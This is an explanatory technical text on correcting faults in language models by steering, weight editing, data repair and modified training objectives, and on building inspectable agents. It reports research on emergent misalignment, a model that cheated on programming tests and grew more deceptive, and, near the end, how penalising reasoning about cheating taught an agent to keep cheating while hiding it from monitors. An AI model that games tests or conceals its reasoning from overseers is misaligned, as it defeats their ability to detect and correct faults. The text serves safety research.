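An engineer who has found the feature behind a fault can correct it in four places: the activations while the model runs, the weights, the training data, or the training objective (the quantity that training is designed to minimise). A change to the activations lasts only while the software around the model keeps making it. The other three corrections end up in the weights, where later training can undo them. The best place to fix a fault is often not where engineers found it, and one well-studied fault largely disappears after a repair that takes little work and no diagnosis.

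### Emergent misalignment

That fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in general. It appears during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

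In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with about 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model fine-tuned on bad car advice that first suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

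The researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had another model judge how many answers were malicious, illegal or unethical. They then looked for the cause among the 2.1 million features of an SAE, using OpenAI's older method of comparing the model before and after training. Of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, ten strongly affected misalignment when the researchers steered with them. The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as villains in fiction. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" feature.

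One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training can easily fit the new examples by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits.

### Changing the activations at run time

To suppress the fault, Wang and colleagues subtracted the feature's direction from the activations at every token. Subtracting too much makes a model incoherent, so they used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. This removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but much less of it from the model trained on bad legal advice.

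A 10% limit on nonsensical answers is reasonable in an experiment about causes, but few companies would release a model that reached it. OpenAI says that steering with a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument". Such steering can also miss part of the fault. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in a model without the fault produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did produce factual errors. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature might therefore stop the illegal recommendations but leave the factual errors.

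The researchers later got a better result by strengthening a feature that had become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most during the bad fine-tuning. One of them, the "assistant persona" feature, is normally most active when the model begins its answer. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model they tested. The other features that reduced misalignment all increased incoherence.

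Many of the features that could repair a misaligned model had little effect when used to misalign a healthy one. They seem to protect against the fault without being its main cause, so an engineer who searched only for the cause would have missed them.

Steering requires very little computing power, and engineers can switch it off at once, which makes it useful in an emergency. But they have to apply it to every running copy of the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. If engineers retrain the model, the steering direction may no longer match the feature, so they have to test it again.

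#### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer could also just tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two small Gemma 2 models from Google. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

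score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the whole score is zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the bridge into an answer that ignores the instruction.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
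|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting easily outperformed the steering methods, and with every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. The probe's result matters most for debugging, because the probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. A probe direction can still work for steering, as when Aghzal and colleagues used one to correct most of their web agent's invented clicks. But an engineer can't infer from a probe's accuracy that steering along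 its direction will work.

AxBench measures how well a method can add a topic to an answer, not how well it can remove a fault. Engineers often look inside a model because prompting has already failed, and in those cases prompting's high score on AxBench is little help.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels for their features. They made better labels by matching features to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had put on their posts. SAE steering then did nearly as well as LoRA, though worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so their result applies to good features, and an SAE may not contain one for the fault an engineer needs to fix. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful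 in a finished product than in research.

### Editing the weights

Engineers can make a correction permanent by changing the weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME, which changes a single stored fact. For example, it can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

ROME first locates the fact by causal tracing. The researchers add noise to the model's representation of the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations one place at a time and check which places bring the answer back. For facts of this kind, those places were mainly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

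The edit treats a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table. The matrix turns a key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, into a value Wk that carries information about it. Suppose the engineer wants the value v\* instead. The simplest change that achieves this is:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The new matrix gives exactly v\* for the key k, but it also changes the value for any other key q by (v\* − Wk)(k·q)/(k·k). If k = (0.6, 0.8) and a related subject has the key q = (1, 0), then k·k = 1 and k·q = 0.6, so the related subject's value changes by 60% of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower.

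ROME's full formula reduces this disturbance by accounting for which keys are common. It can't eliminate the disturbance for every key, because keys, like features, must overlap once they outnumber the dimensions. Each further edit to the same matrix adds another disturbance and can spoil an earlier edit. An engineer who plans hundreds of edits therefore has to retest the old ones as well as the new.

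*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facts are best edited where causal tracing locates them. It compared the results of edits at different layers with the tracing results, which gave almost no guidance about which layer would be best to edit. Engineers could often override a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it.

Tracing can still correctly identify the layer that carries "Paris", even if a change to "Rome" works best in a different layer. Information passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change in any of them may alter the answer.

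An edit to the weights needs no extra software at run time, and every copy of the model includes it. But facts are unusually easy to edit, because each has a subject that can serve as a key. A web agent's habit of clicking on things that don't exist has no such key, so it is harder to see what an engineer would edit.

### Changing the training data

Some faults come from bad training examples, like the mistranslated prompts that Anthropic's researchers linked to Claude's unexpected changes of language. Removing or repairing the examples addresses the cause, but the engineer has to find them and then retrain the model.

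Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are one way to search for them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to make one from a written description of a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Engineers collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other. They do this at several layers and keep the vector that steers the model most strongly.

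An engineer can then measure how far each training example lies along the vector and inspect the highest-scoring examples before training starts. This method finds only examples that express a trait someone thought to describe. It would probably not have flagged Anthropic's mistranslated pairs, because a question in English and an answer in Russian can both be polite and honest.

Features can also reveal a problem in the data soon after training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. Their tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. An engineer monitoring the feature would have had a reason to check the data before any of the 44 test questions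 revealed a fault.

### Changing the training objective

Sometimes the same training examples teach a model both something useful and something harmful, so the engineer can't just delete them. The interpretability company Goodfire gives a toy case in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate.

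The engineer could remove the "pirate" direction from every training update. Goodfire says this eventually fails because the examples still reward pirate slang, so the model learns to represent it another way. Several newer methods are designed to avoid this problem.

#### Adding or removing a direction during training

The first is preventative steering, in which the engineer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the model's reading along the vector is 1, and the new examples would push it to 3. If the engineer adds 2 throughout fine-tuning, the reading is already 3, so training should change the weights less in that direction. When the engineer stops adding 2 after training, the reading should fall back to about 1.

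Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted directions instead. The engineer identifies directions for concepts the model should not rely on and ablates them throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task by other means. The ablation stops when training ends. Neither method requires changing the training examples, but both depend on identifying the right directions beforehand.

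#### Penalising a feature

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty to the training objective. They first let a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, become misaligned. They look for SAE features that can cause the fault in the original model and also repair it in the misaligned copy. Then they fine-tune the original model again with a new objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × blocking loss

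λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a feature that the bad fine-tuning strengthened, the blocking loss is the average of max(0, z − z₀)², where z is the feature's strength in the model under training and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. If z₀ is 1, the penalty is 0.25 when z rises to 1.5 and zero when z falls to 0.8. For a feature that the bad fine-tuning weakened, the loss uses z₀ − z instead.

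In tests with six kinds of bad training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The training task was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, so the researchers were trying to let the model learn a narrow fault without it spreading. The features found using financial advice also worked for the other subjects.

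Misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that other features or layers had taken over the role of the blocked ones. Changes to the method only partly restored the correction. This is the kind of failure Goodfire describes, because the penalty blocked only some of the ways the model could produce the behaviour, while the training examples continued to reward it. The method also requires engineers to produce the fault once before they can prevent it.

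#### Using features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) use probes to train a model to make fewer false claims. Checking claims with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample and trained probes to predict its verdicts from the activations of a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B-IT.

One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates whether they are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspicious claim. Other probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. Scoring a withdrawal or correction with probes costs about a ninetieth as much as the original check.

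The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of the improvement happened at run time:

- The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place, which accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points.
- Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it improved what it wrote next, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections themselves account for the remaining 13 points.

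So 48 of the 58 points depend on the probes continuing to run after release. To reach 58%, the model also had to write 32 versions of each correction, from which a probe chose the best. With the probes and inserted corrections but no additional training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%.

A model trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that score well on the probe while its behaviour stays the same. Prasad and colleagues run their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the new model writes. The new model therefore can't evade the probes by changing its activations, although it might still learn to write false statements that they misclassify. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. This is encouraging,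 but Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so replication by another group would be stronger evidence.

### A repair that needs no diagnosis

Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler repair. They took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. About 120 examples, 2% as many as had caused the misalignment, reduced it to practically zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

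An engineer could have made this repair without knowing that the toxic persona feature existed. The researchers found that feature with an SAE trained on activations from 136 billion tokens of text. If the only aim is to remove this kind of misalignment from this kind of model, the simple repair is the better choice.

It is less clear how long the correction lasts. If 120 examples can reverse the fault, a small amount of later training might bring it back. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few examples, or even on ordinary harmless data, made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

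A diagnosis can still show whether the repair removed the original behaviour or only stopped it from spreading. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with correct code. On a broader set of questions, some bad behaviours had not returned to their normal level after 180 training steps. A company that checked only the main misalignment score could release an assistant that seemed well behaved but still wrote insecure code.

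The same score can also have different causes. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misaligned answers appeared after only 5 to 10 steps, even when the data were harmless. But these models were also incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The researchers suspect the human answers were too unlike the model's own writing. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the answers reduced both the misalignment and the incoherence. An engineer who assumed this was the same fault as before might have wasted time searching for malicious examples.

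Fine-tuning on harmless data can even make a model more misaligned, so adding good examples is not a safe fix for every model. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and already gave some dangerous answers, including unprompted suggestions of suicide. Training it on harmless data written by people raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level.

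Finally, engineers only repair a model if they know something is wrong with it. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment was a relatively easy case. They already knew the bad behaviour, could reproduce it reliably, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. Those conditions made diagnosis easier but also less necessary, because anyone could see whether the simple repair had worked.

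### Tests a correction should pass before release

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The failures above suggest six tests for a corrected agent. Engineers should set the passing score for each one before they see the results.

1. **Test the original fault on new inputs.** These must be separate from the inputs that engineers used to find the feature or choose the steering strength, as they were in the BLOCK-EM experiments. They should also include changes of format, like the one that weakened the repair of the web agent. The number of runs matters too. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

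2. **Test the narrow fault and its wider effects separately.** After emergent misalignment from insecure code, this means checking the security of the model's code as well as its answers to general questions.

3. **Test what the correction could have damaged.** For a web agent, this includes valid clicks, instruction-following and appropriate refusals. For an edited fact, it includes related facts and earlier edits. Engineers should run whole tasks as well as single steps, because one changed action can affect all the later ones.

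4. **Compare the correction with simpler ones.** Engineers should try a better prompt and a small batch of good examples. If the correction uses steering, they should also try a random direction of the same size. When a simpler method works equally well and does no more damage, it is usually the better choice, because there is less to maintain.

5. **Inspect the model with a tool that played no part in the correction.** A probe that supplied the training reward may no longer be a reliable judge of the result. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and a different set for testing. If the agent behaves well but the second tool still detects the fault, the training may have hidden it or moved it to other features.

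6. **Test whether the correction survives.** Engineers should put a copy of the model through the kind of further training they expect to give it, then repeat the other tests. In BLOCK-EM, the misalignment returned only after prolonged fine-tuning, so a test straight after the repair would have missed it. If the correction depends on steering or a monitor, engineers should also switch that off and find out how the agent behaves without it.

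## How can an agent be built so that it can be inspected, and at what cost?

Every repair described so far began with a network that nobody had designed for inspection. Researchers have long argued about whether building readable models from the start is worthwhile, and they now have some measurements to inform the debate.

### The argument over black boxes

The best-known case for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should use a model that people can read directly. The usual alternative is to train an opaque model, or black box, and explain its decisions with a second method. Such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace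 it, and the person relying on them usually can't tell when. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tables of meaningful data, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences.

Retraining a black-box model can also invalidate earlier explanations of it, because many networks can fit the same data equally well while working differently inside. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite research in which the same input counted in favour of a decision in one model and against it in another, although the models were almost equally accurate. They propose fixing a list of concepts before training, so that every new version at least uses the same list.

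Developers can also manipulate explanations. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, give the example of SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A developer can build a model that relies on a sensitive attribute while SHAP credits harmless ones. Sengupta and colleagues want designers to build in separable modules, sparse connections and a permanent record of internal states for auditors to check.

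The first objection to making interpretability a design goal is that the term is ambiguous. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton points out that people want interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, fairness or learning about causes, and often don't specify which. Choosing a simple type of model also doesn't guarantee that engineers can read it. They can follow a decision tree with ten branches, but one with ten thousand may be harder to debug than a small neural network.

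A readable model may also be unable to use patterns that people have no words for. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes how researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Goodfire hopes to find principles in such models that biologists don't yet know. A version of Evo 2 restricted to textbook concepts might contain nothing new to find. Goodfire would rather build tools for existing networks, since engineers can read every weight and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a cell. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view, and Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, has one in the opposite view.

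Finally, a layer with readable labels can mislead people who trust the labels. An engineer is less likely to be fooled by a network with no labels. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "explanation theater", a convincing account that fails under scrutiny.

Rudin's evidence about accuracy doesn't settle whether learned agents can be made readable without losing accuracy, because many of them take images or text as input, and a single pixel or token means very little. For these agents, what designers give up for readability depends on the method they use.

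### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck divides a model into two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary models.

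Let g be the part that predicts concepts and f the part that makes the decision. Engineers can train both together by minimising

total loss = L_t(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c)

where x is the input, y is the correct decision and c is the list of correct concepts. L_t penalises wrong decisions, L_c penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses this loss on the same two tasks, with λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, and warns that the results depend heavily on the choice. At 0.01, a change that lowers the decision loss by 0.03 is worth making even if it raises the concept loss by 2, because the total still falls by 0.01.

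The most obvious extra work is labeling. Labeling ten concepts for each of 36,369 X-rays takes more than 360,000 labels. The bird dataset avoids much of this work by giving every photograph of a species the same labels, but a photograph can then have a label for a wing that isn't visible in it.

#### Correcting one concept

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the design to agents, using concepts that are either true (1) or false (0). For a simple illustration, suppose a web agent has two concepts: c₁ for "the page has a search box" and c₂ for "the page lists products". Its policy scores two actions and takes the higher:

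- type in the search box: 3c₁ − 1
- click a product: 2c₂ − 1

The agent reaches a page that lists products and has no search box, but the concept predictor wrongly gives c₁ = 1. Typing scores 2 and clicking scores 1, so the agent tries to type in a box that doesn't exist. An engineer changes c₁ to 0. Typing now scores −1 and clicking still scores 1, so the agent clicks a product.

The correction also shows that the fault is in the predictor, because the policy's action was reasonable given the concepts it received. If c₁ had been right and the agent had still tried to type, the engineer would have looked for the fault in the policy. Overwriting a concept fixes only one decision, so a lasting fix requires retraining the predictor with more examples of pages without search boxes.

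#### Choosing the concepts

Designers have to choose the concepts in advance, and a poor choice can rule out a good policy. Raman and colleagues give an example with four positions in a loop. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at position 1 or 3 and nothing at 2 or 4. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay at odd positions and move away from even ones, and its average reward is 9.5. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", it can't distinguish positions 1, 2 and 4. It has to move away from all three, even though position 1 gives a reward, and its average falls to 9.1.

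They measure this kind of confusion with a quantity ε. For any two states that the concepts fail to distinguish, they compare the long-run reward that follows from each action, and ε is the largest difference they find. The reward lost by using the concepts is then at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 200ε. An agent that earns at most 1 per step can't earn more than 10 in total at that setting, so the guarantee is worthless once ε reaches 0.05. It also assumes perfect concept predictions. Raman and colleagues prove that even a very accurate predictor can ruin the policy if its few errors fall in the worst places.

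The algorithm chooses concepts that keep ε low, but someone still has to supply the list of candidates. In tests, the sets it chose matched or beat sets chosen by hand, and they also made overwriting wrong concepts more effective.

The bottleneck may reduce performance only slightly. *Prism* (2026) describes agents with such a bottleneck that play the board game Go. With PPO, a common training method, the difference in performance between agents with and without the bottleneck was within noise. The researchers then replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept applied. For a concept labelled C16, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 applied in only 15.4% of positions. Doing the same for another concept, which applied in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. An engineer who starts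 with the most common concepts could easily overlook a more important one. Overwriting a concept wrongly can also do great damage, as *Escaping Local Views* (2026) found in a team of game agents.

#### Leakage

A concept can be accurate and still carry information beyond what its label describes. Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen when the predictor gives probabilities instead of 0s and 1s. Suppose every page in a test set has a search box, so the true value of that concept can't help the agent choose between searching and clicking. If the predictor gives 0.9 on pages where the agent should search and 0.7 on pages where it should click, the policy can choose correctly every time. An engineer would read both numbers as "there is probably a search box" and miss that the policy uses the difference between them to choose an action. Correcting both to 1 would remove that difference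 and make the agent worse.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if

I(predicted concept; decision) > I(true concept; decision)

In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the action. If the two actions are equally common, the predicted concept gives 1 bit, which is enough to determine the action.

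Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they count both 0.9 and 0.7 as correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a better check that starts with the concepts least related to the decision. Engineers train two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the predicted values of these concepts and the other from the true values. If the first does better, the predicted values contain information about the decision that the true values don't.

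A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much extra information about the answer leaked through the concepts in four designs. The original concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but its concepts are clean because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from them. These figures come from a single training run. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found, in tests on mostly synthetic data, that the choice of measuring tool also matters.

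Designers can reduce leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1. The policy then loses much of the information that the concept list omits, and those omissions may have caused the leakage.

#### A bottleneck in a language model

No list of concepts can cover everything people write about, so Madsen and colleagues built a bottleneck that leaves room for concepts not on the list. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and fills in hidden words in blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. The researchers extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens with them. This removes most of the human labelling, but Steerling-8B is then trained on any mistakes the labelling model makes.

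Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, its activation is a sum of three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so engineers can divide each candidate word's score exactly among the three. Suppose a word scores 4, with 1.5 from named concepts, 2 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. The researchers' measure of "concept contribution" includes both kinds of concept, so it would be 3.5/4, or 87.5%, although named concepts account for only 37.5% of the score.

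Steerling-8B scored 89.3% on this measure after training to follow instructions, but the figure shouldn't be read as the share of the model that people can understand. The same training increased the overlap between the named and unnamed parts from 1.55 to 2.86 on the researchers' measure, which weakens the claim that each part has a separate function.

Engineers can steer the model with a concept's direction without estimating it first, because the direction is one of the model's parameters. Steering still has side effects, though. When the researchers subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by subtracting the concept only from words whose scores it had raised.

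### Policies as decision trees and programs

If a concept bottleneck uses ten true-or-false concepts, its policy can receive at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, and an engineer could check the action for every one. Engineers also aim for this kind of complete check when they distill a neural network into a decision tree. They train the network to do the task, then train a tree to imitate it and use the tree in its place.

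The usual starting point is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows.

1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree. It will make mistakes and reach states that the network would have avoided.
4. Ask the network what it would do in those states, add the answers to the examples, and fit a new tree.
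5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake matters more, so the tree can use its few branches for those decisions. A state's weight is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. If those values are 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, and if they are 10 and 2, it is 8.

A decision tree is a finite list of conditions, which makes it possible to prove things about its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and makes a decision every half-second. Its tree contains the rule "brake if an obstacle is within 2.5 metres". In the worst case, the obstacle is just beyond 2.5 metres, and the robot travels another metre before it decides again, which leaves 1.5 metres. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so it always stops at least half a metre short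 of a stationary obstacle. No number of test runs could establish this for every starting distance. The proof depends on the brakes and the distance sensor working as described.

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of this kind for small systems. They showed that one tree would never lose a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. For the Atari version of Pong, they gave the tree a short list of meaningful quantities instead of the raw screen.

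The main limit on the method is that a tree needs inputs such as "distance to obstacle", which a web page or a camera image doesn't provide directly. Engineers can train a network to supply them, as they do in some structured driving systems, but then the proof covers only what happens after the network. Even if the tree has a correct rule for pages without search boxes, it still fails if the network detects a search box that isn't there.

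Some methods use rules only to describe a policy and leave the network in control. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from the behaviour of trained agents, using terms defined by a person. They measure how often the rules match what the agent does. Such rules can help an engineer form a hypothesis, but a proof about the rules does not apply to the network. Even close agreement may not last through a whole task. If the rules match the network on 99% of steps and the errors are independent, they match it for 100 steps in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

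### Weight-sparse transformers

Concept bottlenecks and trees both need a vocabulary that people choose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to make transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, interpretable without one. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. They force most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

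After each training update, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

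One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

#### Predicting a fault from a circuit

A circuit for closing Python lists comes closer to what a debugger needs. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, then comparing the average with a threshold.

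This suggested a fault that nobody had looked for. If the threshold is 0.07, a nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.10, so the model correctly treats it as nested. If the list grows to 80 tokens, the average falls to 0.025, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

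This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, because their explanation predicted a failure on new inputs, as Lee and colleagues ask of a diagnosis. But studying each of the three circuits by hand took about a day of work, and the researchers chose those circuits because they looked simple. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly understandable.

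Individual weights may be interpretable too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models. A weight can still belong to several circuits, so editing it can have side effects here too.

#### Connecting sparse and dense models

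Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They therefore tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate between the two models' activations.

In one test, the researchers gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single" and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well. Both tests used dense models with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

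Sparse models can also serve as a test for tools that engineers use on dense ones. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. In each layer of the paper's main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in the restricted part are active for any token. Another language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

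Because these neurons are readable, the researchers could check whether an SAE finds the units that the model uses. They compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction in the SAE. The average similarity was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An engineer who finds a suspicious SAE feature in an ordinary model should therefore be careful about treating it as one of the units that the model uses.

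### Keeping written reasoning readable

Developers can also make readable written reasoning a design goal for an agent, and avoid training that would make the reasoning harder to read. The reasoning is informative because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and has to use the text as working memory on a long task.

Penalising bad intentions whenever they appear in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide them. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time. Cheating always passes, but a monitor deducts 1 point if the reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.4 points on average, cheating earns 0 if the reasoning mentions it, and cheating earns 1 if the reasoning doesn't.

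| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 |

Penalising an agent's reasoning during training can make its faults harder to find. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating but mentioned it less. Before the penalty, an engineer could have found the fault by reading the model's reasoning. Developers who want to keep that option leave the reasoning out of the reward and judge only the final result. Training against probes and other safety measurements raises the same concern.

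To keep an agent's reasoning open to inspection, developers choose not to use a training signal. They may have to tolerate reasoning that is rambling or unpleasant and keep it from users, because pressure to make it presentable could also make it less honest. These drawbacks are hard to express as a single figure.

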